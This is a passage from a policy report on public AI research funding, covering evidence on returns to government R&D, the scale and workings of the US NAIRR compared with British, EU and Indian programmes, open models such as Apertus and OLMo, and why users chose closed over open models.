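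The testers also need to be independent. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He fears that evaluators who earn much less than the company employees they work beside will soon apply for jobs at the company. Hassabis's industry-funded body could pay better, but it would then depend on the companies it tests. With only five or six large contributors, it would be more vulnerable to pressure from any one of them than FINRA, which has thousands of member firms. A compulsory levy, set by law, would at least stop a company from withholding its share after a bad result.

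Anthropic has already given one outside group, METR, unusual access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic did let METR disclose the removal. The company's reason may well be sincere, but any company in a close race could give it. METR can publish only what it has permission to publish, whereas a government inspector with legal powers could read the same evidence in confidence and order the company to stop.

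## What public research money has returned

Even if companies spend too little on reusable knowledge, governments may not spend research money well. To measure the results, economists have to estimate what would have happened without the money. This is hard because governments may raise research budgets when the economy needs a stimulus, or when a field already looks promising and would have advanced anyway.

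### Sudden changes in federal budgets

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Andrew Fieldhouse of Texas A&M University and Karel Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas tracked American productivity after large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Their main measure is total factor productivity, the part of business output that hours worked and the amount of capital do not explain.

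Fieldhouse and Mertens began with the money Congress approved for 1947 to 2019, because agencies often spend it years later, when people already expect the spending. They found 257 cases in which an agency's research budget rose by at least 5 percent after inflation or fell by at least 2.5 percent. For each one, they read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress acted. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus. The rest had other motives, such as the space race or President Nixon's "war on cancer". They then estimated how productivity moved over the next 15 years, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, research spending and the share prices of innovative industries.

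The gains came slowly. An increase in non-defence budgets that raised the government's research capital by 1 percent hardly changed productivity for several years, but had raised it by about 0.2 percent by the end of the 15 years. (Research capital is all past research spending, less an allowance for knowledge going out of date.) The effect was statistically clear only from about the eighth year. Part of the delay was in spending the money, since spending barely changed for the first six quarters and peaked after about six years.

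### What a return of 140 to 210 percent means

Some of that 0.2 percent came from schools, roads and other public works, which also expanded after research budgets rose. Excluding their effect, 1 percent more research capital raised productivity by about 0.11 percent. Government research capital averaged about 6 percent of GDP, so 1 percent of it equaled 0.06 percent of GDP. A gain of 0.11 percent of GDP is about 1.8 times that, a return of roughly 180 percent a year. Other reasonable assumptions and methods gave returns of 140 to 210 percent.

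An extra dollar of research capital raises national output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year for as long as the knowledge keeps its value. Most of this goes to companies, workers and customers, not to the Treasury. The knowledge is assumed to lose about 16 percent of its value each year. If ρ is the yearly return, δ the rate at which knowledge loses value and r the discount rate, a dollar spent once has a present value of ρ/(r + δ). With a return of 171 percent and a discount rate of 7 percent, that is 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43.

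Fieldhouse and Mertens' estimate of a 171 percent return on non-defence public research is far above most estimates for private research. They cite other economists' figures of 55 percent for the return to society on private research and 67 percent for all American research, and point out that these are compatible with their own. If non-defence public research makes up 21 percent of the total and returns 171 percent, and defence research returns nothing, private research has to return 56 percent for the overall return to be 67 percent. One likely reason for the gap between public and private returns is that 34 cents of each federal non-defence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar.

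On these estimates, non-defence government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

| Period | Yearly productivity growth (percentage points) | Part due to non-defence government research |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| 1970–89 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 2010–21 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Total federal research spending has fallen from more than 1.8 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s to 0.75 percent, according to *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025).

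Other countries benefit too. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the worldwide return on American non-defence research is about twice the domestic return, so the United States keeps about half the gain. Supporters of wide access may welcome this, but a government that funds open AI research to stay ahead of China may not.

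### Defence research and the space race

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from defence research within 15 years, though their estimates vary so much that they are compatible with a sizeable benefit or none. One plausible explanation for the lack of a clear gain is secrecy, because other firms cannot build on classified work. Another is that defence budgets go mostly to developing particular weapons. *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy's review of this research, includes a somewhat more favourable result from Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, who found small long-run gains in industries across several rich countries. Clancy warns that their figures may include some benefits of non-defence research.

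The non-defence result relies heavily on the space race, when huge swings in NASA's budget made the estimates much more precise. Without NASA, the central estimate hardly changes in most versions, but the margin of error widens a lot. Dropping the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the result only marginally significant. Clancy raises a related worry about Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed Congress both that the Soviet Union was ahead and that space research was likely to succeed. If budgets tend to rise when success is already likely, the average return will look too high. Controlling for share prices helps only if investors saw the same opportunities.

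### Following public research into firms

*Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) studies individual firms, which gives it thousands of cases to compare instead of the single case of the American economy. It uses patents to identify which firms were best placed to benefit from each agency's research. For example, a solar-panel company's patents overlap in subject much more with the Energy Department's than with a health agency's, so a change in energy research should affect the company more than a change in health research. (Arnaud Dyèvre was at the London School of Economics when he wrote the paper. The figures here are from the June 2024 version.)

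Dyèvre turned the overlaps into weights that add up to 1 for each firm. If NASA has a weight of 0.25, a 4 percent rise in NASA-backed patents increases the firm's exposure to public research by about 1 percent. But a breakthrough could lead an agency and a firm to patent more at the same time. To avoid mistaking that for a spillover, he used only the changes in exposure he could predict from agencies' budgets five years earlier. He also left out arms makers, drug companies and others that sell a lot to the government.

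In 6,499 observations of listed companies between 1950 and 2020, a 1 percent rise in exposure increased a firm's productivity by 0.023 to 0.025 percent over the next five years, and the gain was still there after ten years. Firms with more exposure had not been growing significantly faster beforehand, which makes it more likely that the research caused the gain. When Dyèvre kept only the 47 budget changes with the clearest political causes, the effect rose to about 0.07 percent.

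These numbers are small, but they reflect only a 1 percent change in research. Clancy, who has worked with Dyèvre on other articles, compares the 0.024 percent gain with American growth per person of about 1.8 percent a year. The gain is about 1.3 percent of a year's growth, though he advises against taking this rough comparison too seriously.

Dyèvre's best-known claim, that spillovers from public research are two to three times as strong as those from private research, is less well supported. It relies on a second method, which uses the chance assignment of patent examiners. Some examiners approve many more applications than others, and applicants cannot choose their examiner. Firms were therefore exposed to more patented research when others working on similar technologies happened to get lenient examiners. With this method, a 1 percent rise in exposure to public research increased productivity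 by about 0.08 percent. The estimate for private research was about half as large, but its standard error was more than five times the estimate, so private spillovers could easily be just as strong.

It is also unclear which firms gain most. Dyèvre found larger productivity gains among smaller firms, although even the smaller ones are listed companies. *Heterogeneous Effects of Public R&D Spillovers and Structural Change*, a working paper that uses a similar method, found that larger, older and more research-intensive firms benefit more, and that the effect is much weaker in services than in manufacturing.

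### Small grants to small firms

National averages cannot show whether a particular grant programme works. Sabrina Howell of New York University studied a US Energy Department programme that gives research money to small companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will win, so a company just above the cut-off should be much like one just below it, except that it gets the money.

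Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used data on more than 4,500 companies that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 increased a company's number of employees by about 19 percent and its revenue by 15 percent. It also increased the company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 percent. The patent figure is uncertain, as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the gain in Howell's 2017 article as "at least 30 percent". Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that a grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Howell wrote the 2019 report for the department whose grants it judges, but the ranking method leaves less room for favourable interpretation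 than a survey of winners would.

The second-stage grants, worth up to $1 million, did much less than the smaller first-stage grants and had no clear effect on jobs, revenue or wages. Howell writes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that almost 40 percent of first-stage winners did not apply for the second grant. These were disproportionately companies that had already attracted venture capital. The rules deterred some of the strongest candidates by barring firms from changing their business strategy or being mostly owned by investors.

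The same summary reports that US Air Force grants for narrowly specified projects had no measurable effect on innovation, while competitions that let companies propose their own ideas led to more patents, venture capital and military use. In a public AI programme, the rules for awarding money may matter as much as the size of the budget.

Howell's comparison measures a grant's effect on the winner, but leaves out benefits to other firms and any business the winner takes from a rival. The benefits to others may be large. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that for every patent produced by the Energy Department's small-business grantees, other firms and inventors produce about three more.

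### Whether these returns apply to AI

Direct causal evidence on AI is missing. None of these studies separates AI from other research, and no known study compares publicly funded AI papers, patents or firms with similar ones that did not receive public funding. The available figures are descriptive. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that public and non-profit bodies funded about 51 percent of papers at leading AI conferences, and big technology companies about 10 percent. Researchers might have written many of these papers without public money.

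*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits federal funding with supporting the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and early work on neural networks, but says private money has paid for most recent breakthroughs. Remembered successes are a poor guide to the average project, however, and some of these took half a century to yield benefits.

Public research money may return less in AI than it did over the postwar period, when government and business research capital were on average about the same size. Companies far outspend governments on AI, so a company is more likely to do the same work without public money. Howell saw signs of this among larger firms that won many grants, and found that grants had the strongest effects on firms that were short of money, which the leading AI companies are not.

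However, public research does not usually displace private research. In the federal data, each extra dollar of non-defence research capital came with up to 20 cents more private research capital. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (2025) found a larger effect from a French programme of academic research, in which each €1 led to another €0.81 of private research spending. Neither estimate comes from a field where public projects compete with very rich companies for specialists and chips.

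AI knowledge may also go out of date unusually fast. If it lost 50 percent of its value each year instead of 16 percent, with the same yearly return at the start, the $7.43 would fall to 1.71/(0.07 + 0.50), or $3.00. A public model that trails the frontier could lose value even faster. A good method lasts longer; developers still use the transformer, which dates from 2017. Public spending is also slow to produce results. If Congress approved a programme in 2027 and it followed the historical pattern, clear productivity gains would appear only around 2035, long after a machine bought in the first year had become obsolete.

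The grants that did best in Howell's study were worth up to $150,000, whereas a single large training run at the frontier can cost around $100 million. A small grant could pay for a dataset, a test or an adapted model, but nothing in her results suggests that a thousand such grants would produce a frontier laboratory.

The evidence on training researchers is more encouraging. The increase in new science and engineering doctorates peaked at more than 1 percent about ten years after non-defence budgets rose. Researchers can work with newer models once the ones they trained on are obsolete. Many will move to companies, but the federal estimates already include what such researchers contribute there, because those estimates measure productivity across American business.

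Private money also seems to be a poor substitute for public money in supporting some work. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose fields lost federal funding. These researchers became nearly half as likely to found a high-tech start-up and twice as likely to be named on a patent. They published less, especially basic research. Howell attributes this partly to a switch to company funders, who often claim rights over the results. Universities that depend on AI companies for money or computing could see a similar shift, although the study did not look at AI separately.

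The historical returns are therefore a better argument for funding open methods, data, tests and training than for funding a public competitor to the largest companies. The 140 to 210 percent return is an average over many projects and seven decades, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that future returns may differ. Funders could learn more by applying Howell's method to AI funding. They would need to rank applicants for grants or computing time, keep the rankings, and follow the applicants just above and below the cut-off for several years.

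## What public AI programmes provide, and at what scale

Most public AI programmes lend researchers computer time, and a few also train models. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024, gives academics access to computers, data and software that federal agencies and companies already have.

### How researchers get computing from NAIRR

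Applicants to the NAIRR pilot must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, usually a university or non-profit, and their project must involve AI. Maytal Dahan, who works on the pilot's website at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, explains the rest of the process in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026). A team submits a proposal of up to three pages describing its goal and how it calculated the chip time it needs. At least two reviewers read the proposal. A committee with a member from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and sometimes gives them less than they asked for. Teams get an answer within three months, have a year to use their allocation and must publish what they produce.

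Teachers can apply too. In one of Dahan's examples, 150 students working on a final project each use at least half a chip for ten hours a week over two weeks, for a total of 3,000 hours of chip time.

The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests. But reviewers want evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale before, which favours laboratories that already had access to large machines. NAIRR partly makes up for this with three-month starter projects, for which applicants submit only a short form and get an answer within two weeks. Newcomers can use these projects to collect the test results they need for a larger request.

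Companies donate much of what NAIRR offers. Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to their models, Microsoft provides cloud computing, and Databricks and Hugging Face provide software. Donors can also stop contributing, and in January 2026 Dahan listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "On Pause".

Companies that donate also gain some influence, because their representatives sit on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. This option does not help a researcher who needs a developer's permission to examine its closed model for faults.

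The programme is growing quickly. It reached more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for proposals to run NAIRR. After two and a half years the total was about 900, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. In September 2026 NSF reported more than 800 research projects. These last two totals probably differ because Bruch's includes people who used NAIRR for teaching.

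### What the $35 million pays for

Also in September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to set up and run a NAIRR operations centre with its Texas partner. The new centre will build a single national website, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply machines and data.

The award averages $7 million a year, mostly for staff and software. NSF's call for proposals bars the centre from spending any of it on buying or operating the computers that researchers use, and from running competitions to choose which machines join NAIRR.

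The money for the machines comes from much larger budgets. NSF's office for research computing spent $249 million on about 380 awards in fiscal year 2025 (NSF, 2026), though much of that was not specifically for AI. The White House has proposed $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to the university newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

It is unclear whether NAIRR's own funding rose in fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $30 million for it that year, according to Federal Budget IQ and the University of Colorado, but the table of AI spending in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) marks 2026 as "TBD". The same table shows $965 million for all of NSF's AI work in 2025 and a request for $655 million in 2027, a cut of about a third. Congress may well refuse the cut, since it gave NSF more than twice what the president had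 requested for 2026.

Researchers also need staff to use the chips. A NAIRR allocation provides computing but does not pay salaries, and NSF has been cancelling some of the grants that do. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the cancellations began in April 2025 and included grants for work on detecting deepfakes. A professor who has lost a grant can still apply for computer time but may have no student to run the experiments.

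### From a company cluster to a single project

Dahan's slides list five federally funded machines with a total of 1,360 chips from the generation of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI started up its Colossus cluster in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, or about 74 times as many.

NAIRR also divides its chips among many projects. NSF reported a total of just over 400 teams and educators after 18 months, and Bruch reported about 900 a year later, which implies that about 500 joined in that year. If each used its allocation for a full year, about 500 would be sharing the 1,360 chips at any time. That is an average of 2.7 chips each, or about 24,000 chip-hours a year, which would cost around $36,000 at the $1.50 per chip-hour implied by the Airbus proposal.

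The table shows how long each amount of computing would take to train two models. The first is the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that Epoch AI estimates took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The second takes 10²⁶ operations, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The times are for chips that each run at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

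| Computing | Chips | Qwen3-235B | A model needing 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project's average share | 2.7 | 140 years | 2,900 years |
| All five NAIRR machines | 1,360 | 102 days | 5.8 years |
| Colossus as it was in 2024 | 100,000 | 33 hours | 29 days |

The middle row overstates NAIRR's capacity in two ways. The five machines are at different sites and could not easily work together on one model, and they also serve researchers outside the programme. However, the count leaves out about 900 older A100 chips, other specialised hardware and everything that companies donate.

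An average share is still useful. With 24,000 chip-hours, a team could fine-tune open-weight models many times, test them thoroughly or study what happens inside them. If nothing went wrong, it could even train a small model of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on about 800 billion tokens of text. Work such as KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models tie and untie knots, doesn't need a company's cluster. Researchers at Cornell used a NAIRR starter allocation for it and found that the models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complicated.

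But many ideas for training methods need testing on models of several sizes, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. A team with an average share could run the small tests and perhaps one of medium size. It could not test the method on a model as large as Qwen3-235B, and would have to persuade a company to do so.

The US government can support larger projects when it concentrates its computing on fewer of them. Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on the Aurora supercomputer to develop AI models for RNA drugs, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026). Each node, or linked computer, in Aurora has six graphics chips, so the award came to 7.8 million chip-hours. That is more than 300 times the average NAIRR share, although the chips are of a different make. NAIRR could make awards of this size, but two would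 use up more than a year of its H100-class capacity.

### Britain, the EU, India and California

Other governments have put more chips into their programmes than NAIRR has in its five newest machines. The figures below for Britain, the EU and India are from 2025 and have probably grown since.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | $30 million for 2026, apart from the machines | 1,360 H100-class | Free |
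| AI Research Resource (UK) | £225 million for its largest machine, Isambard-AI | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | Free to approved projects |
| AI factories (EU) | About €10 billion, including national money | About 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest machine | Free to researchers and small firms |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years, for computing and other work | About 38,000 of several makes | About 75 US cents an hour |

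Isambard-AI alone has four times as many H100-class chips as the five American machines, though Britain has a fifth of America's population. In 2025 the British government planned to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*).

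The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. Under the rules published in 2025, a small firm could get 5,000 chip-hours to try out an idea, or up to 50,000 through a fast track with an answer promised within days. The larger amount is about twice the average NAIRR share. Requests above 50,000 need a fuller review.

The planned gigafactories are meant for training much larger models. The European Commission announced four in February 2025 as part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, according to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* by Privacy International, a campaign group wary of such spending. The Commission later raised the number to as many as five, with around 100,000 advanced chips in each, and expected private investors to pay much of the cost. One gigafactory would match Colossus as it was in 2024. The leading companies would probably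 have far larger clusters by the time it opened, but it could train models that no public machine in Europe can now train in a reasonable time.

In India, private companies own the chips. The government chooses the suppliers and pays part of the bill, so start-ups and researchers rent at a discount. The government has also concentrated its support more than NAIRR has. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, one and a half times what NAIRR's five machines could supply to all their users in a year.

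California is at a much earlier stage. A 2025 state law that also sets safety rules for large AI developers created a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The group must report by January 1, 2027, but under the law even this planning depends on funding from the legislature. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a group of universities that already runs its own machines. NSF has announced a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, which states could help fund.

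### Apertus and OLMo

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the national model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on public supercomputers. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. They excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, including copies made before the owners objected.

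Training the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours. That would cost around $9 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, not counting staff, failed experiments or the smaller model. NAIRR's five machines could in principle do the same computing in six months if they did nothing else.

The larger model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, released 14 months earlier, in the developers' own tests of general knowledge and reasoning. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. It is much further behind current models, because companies have released several better generations since.

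A shortage of computing does not explain this gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 30 percent more than for Qwen3-235B, yet the Qwen model is far better at mathematics and programming. It uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, which let Alibaba train it on 36 trillion tokens with less computing. Alibaba also did much more post-training. Apertus had other aims, such as covering small languages and respecting website owners' wishes, which may have lowered its scores on standard tests. A government that hopes to catch up by buying chips would also need people with the companies' experience in design, data and post-training.

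OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The institute releases its models' weights, data, code and intermediate versions so other researchers can follow how a model changed during training. OLMo 3, from November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The institute estimated that the larger one cost about $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100s running for 56 days at $2 an hour. In the institute's own tests, that model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which was about seven months older and had trained on roughly six times as much text. Both performed well below the best closed models of the time.

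Private money paid for most of the early work on OLMo, but the Allen Institute for AI, which develops it, now has substantial public support. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the institute's project to build fully open models for scientific research. The combined $152 million would cover the chip time for about 55 training runs like OLMo 3's, so most of it can go to staff, data and experiments. Nvidia could sell more chips if scientists adopt the models.

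Apertus and OLMo 3 have few users compared with large companies' models, and OLMo 3 has a small fraction of Llama's downloads. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to Swiss businesses, and the Public AI Inference Utility lets anyone try it for free. Most people who want a capable free model have better choices, but researchers studying how training data affects a model's answers have few alternatives, because most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private.

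The United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* warns that an open licence does not supply the chips and skills needed to run a model. The UN-backed standard for digital public goods covers open software and data, but no AI system had been formally recognised under it when the report came out in 2026.

### How governments divide the work with companies

Nearly all these programmes depend on companies, but in different ways. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, studied nine governments: Britain, Canada, China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They describe four approaches. (Sitaraman has also argued for an American public option, and Mozilla, which favours open models, co-hosted the conference behind the study.)

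In outsourced provision, the government hires companies to supply computing or software, as BABL AI's *New Vanderbilt Paper Charts Global Surge in Government-Led AI Development* explains. India's discounted chips are a good example. This approach lets the government start quickly without running a data centre, but leaves it with nothing to offer researchers if it stops paying or the suppliers find better customers.

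NAIRR looks more like networked collaboration, in which a government connects resources that belong to universities, agencies and companies. This costs little for what it offers, since most of the machines already exist. But it relies on donors who can leave, and the paused cloud services show why that is a weakness.

In state-corporate fusion, the government and the company are hard to tell apart. One example is G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. A government with that much influence can build quickly and direct a company towards national goals. But the public may have no more say in its decisions than in a private company's, and competitors may struggle to win government contracts.

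With a public option, the government provides the service itself. Switzerland was not in the study, but its Apertus model comes close because public institutions own the supercomputer, employ the developers and chose the training data, although the chips came from Nvidia.

A country can use several of these approaches at once. The United States, for example, runs its own supercomputers at national laboratories and relies on company donations for part of NAIRR. The better choice depends on what a government is worried about. Owning machines helps if cloud prices rise, but it does much less for researchers who need to study the best closed models.

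### What users' numbers can show

Governments have mostly reported how many people their programmes reach. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students and describes some of their projects. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, showed how attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The discovery was useful, but the team might have made it on another computer. NSF says that many teams would otherwise have found their work difficult or impossible. This is plausible, since a typical academic has only about four chips, but the user counts do not show how many teams were in that position.

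No known evaluation has compared NAIRR's users with similar researchers who did not get computing from it. NSF could use Howell's method of comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, using records it should already have. Evaluators could also study cases where the matching committee reduced an allocation because a machine was full. Two equally good teams may receive different amounts of chip time largely by luck in such cases, so any later difference in their papers, software or students' careers would be good evidence of what the extra time was worth.

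*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends that continued funding depend on regular reports of outcomes. NAIRR's new operations centre has to propose its own measures of success, and NSF will review its performance after 24 months, in about September 2028. Numbers of users and training sessions would be the easiest measures to collect by then. They would show whether the website and support staff were reaching more people, but comparing research results would probably take longer than 24 months.

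## How wider access affects output, prices and inequality

Public AI programmes mostly count the people they reach, but a country gains when those people go on to use AI regularly and produce more with it. Even then, the benefits may go mostly to firms that were already doing well. The best evidence comes from software development, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record much of what they do.

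### How fast prices are falling

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score over time. In January 2025, a reasoning model from OpenAI could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

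In the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) explains that the 13-fold figure is an average over five tests of maths, science and games. Costs fall fastest for new abilities, by 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Mozilla tracked the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 and found a 60-fold fall in cost over 45 months, or only threefold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

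Spending on AI can rise even when prices fall, because people give it more and longer tasks. At a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), average monthly spending per developer on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. Benchmark prices also leave out the time people spend checking the answers.

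### Why users paid more for closed models

Open-weight models are usually much cheaper than closed ones, yet in 2025 most paying users chose closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied this with daily prices and usage from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many developers' models. (Frank Nagle is at MIT and is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Daniel Yue is at Georgia Tech.)

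From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of the text and earned 96 percent of the revenue. That summer, they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on a test of PhD-level science. When Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and scores, the open ones were used 63 to 88 percent less, though the gap was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

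To estimate how much users could have saved, they matched models on OpenRouter by name to test results published on two sites. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher. If they found one, they calculated the saving from moving all of the closed model's use to it. Otherwise, they assumed the closed model's users did not switch. If several open models qualified, they calculated the saving separately for the best, the cheapest and the best value.

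Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which the Brussels hospital runs, was one of the models that often went unused. It scored 75 percent on the science test, compared with 67 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a programming test. GPT-4.1 had far more use, even though it cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen3-235B cost $0.18.

In the simulation, switching reduced average prices by about 70 percent and raised average test scores by about 14 percent. Nagle and Yue then applied the median saving of 70.6 percent to an estimated $35.1 billion in worldwide spending on this kind of service in 2025, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion.

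### How much of the $24.8 billion is real

OpenRouter handles less than 1 percent of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate is cautious because people who choose a service that makes switching easy are probably more open to alternatives than other customers. They may be right, but OpenRouter's data are not enough to confirm it. The data also leave out organisations that run open models on their own servers, as the Brussels hospital does, and those that buy closed models directly from the developers. Closed models' share of all AI use could therefore have been higher or lower than 80 percent.

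The size of the market is uncertain too. Nagle and Yue started with a survey-based estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth for the rest of the year. Two other methods gave totals of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. Across the three methods, the possible saving ranges from $20 billion to $48 billion.

A more serious omission is the cost of switching. OpenRouter's prices include hosting, but a company that changes models also has to rewrite its prompts, adapt its software and test everything again. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (Eastwood), Nagle acknowledges that the estimate leaves out these costs and that they vary greatly. Suppose switching costs $30,000 and cuts a company's AI bill by 70 percent. A company that spends $10,000 a month on AI would recover the cost in a little over four months. One that spends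 $500 a month would need about seven years, and both models would be obsolete well before then.

A cheaper model can also cost more overall if it is less reliable. At average 2025 prices, a task that uses 10,000 tokens cost 1.9 cents on a closed model and 0.2 cents on an open one. If each failure takes $5 worth of an employee's time to fix, one extra failure in about 300 tasks cancels the saving. Ordinary benchmarks are too imprecise to rule out a difference that small, and some differences are much larger. When Mozilla compared how well models find several facts in about a million tokens of text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

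Users could also have saved some of the money by moving to newer closed models, many of which were cheap too. If open models had disappeared, their users would therefore have paid only about $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year for equally good closed ones. This estimate excludes any pressure that open models put on closed models' prices.

Nagle and Yue describe the $24.8 billion as the implied value of everything that kept people using closed models. Some of it is well spent on reliability or legal protection, and some is wasted. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) thinks many engineering teams do not know about the latest open models. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

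Use has since moved towards open models. According to Mozilla, Google's models received the most text requests of any developer's on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek's overtook them on August 3, 2026. This change and the large number of open models in that month's top ten suggest that many users' attachment to closed models was temporary, although open models also improved during the year. Revenue had barely moved towards open models by the first edition of Mozilla's report, in which Mozilla estimated that they had about a third of use and 4 percent of revenue.

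The savings may not last either. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Other companies can host the published weights for less, which should limit such increases.

### Why open models stall before production

Many developers who use an open model have not put it into a working product. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Among users of open models, 51 percent had them in live use, compared with 63 percent among users of closed models. Half the developers used both kinds, so some may experiment with an open model and then give customers a closed one.

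A shortage of money or staff does not seem to explain the gap. The share of professional developers with closed models in production was 54 percent at small firms and 73 percent at large ones. For open models, it was 53 percent at small firms and 57 percent at large ones. SlashData concludes that the tools are the problem, since large firms could have paid to overcome a shortage of money or staff. But large firms may also have stricter security rules, or existing contracts that make closed models easier to approve.

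Developers' complaints give some support to SlashData's explanation. High infrastructure costs were the most common complaint, at 27 percent, followed by security and compliance at 26 percent, maintenance at 24 percent and difficult deployment at 23 percent. Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. Mozilla also found that developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as those who still used them, but complained more about operating the models.

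If that is right, free chips would solve only part of the problem. A public programme could also pay a team to keep a model running, test each new version and write instructions for upgrading, so that a hundred hospitals would not each have to do it. Mozilla, which favours open models, wants more investment of this kind. Its survey is correlational, however, and the developers who gave up may have had harder projects or less experience. A funder could test whether technical support helps by offering it to a random half of its applicants and comparing how many in each half reached production.

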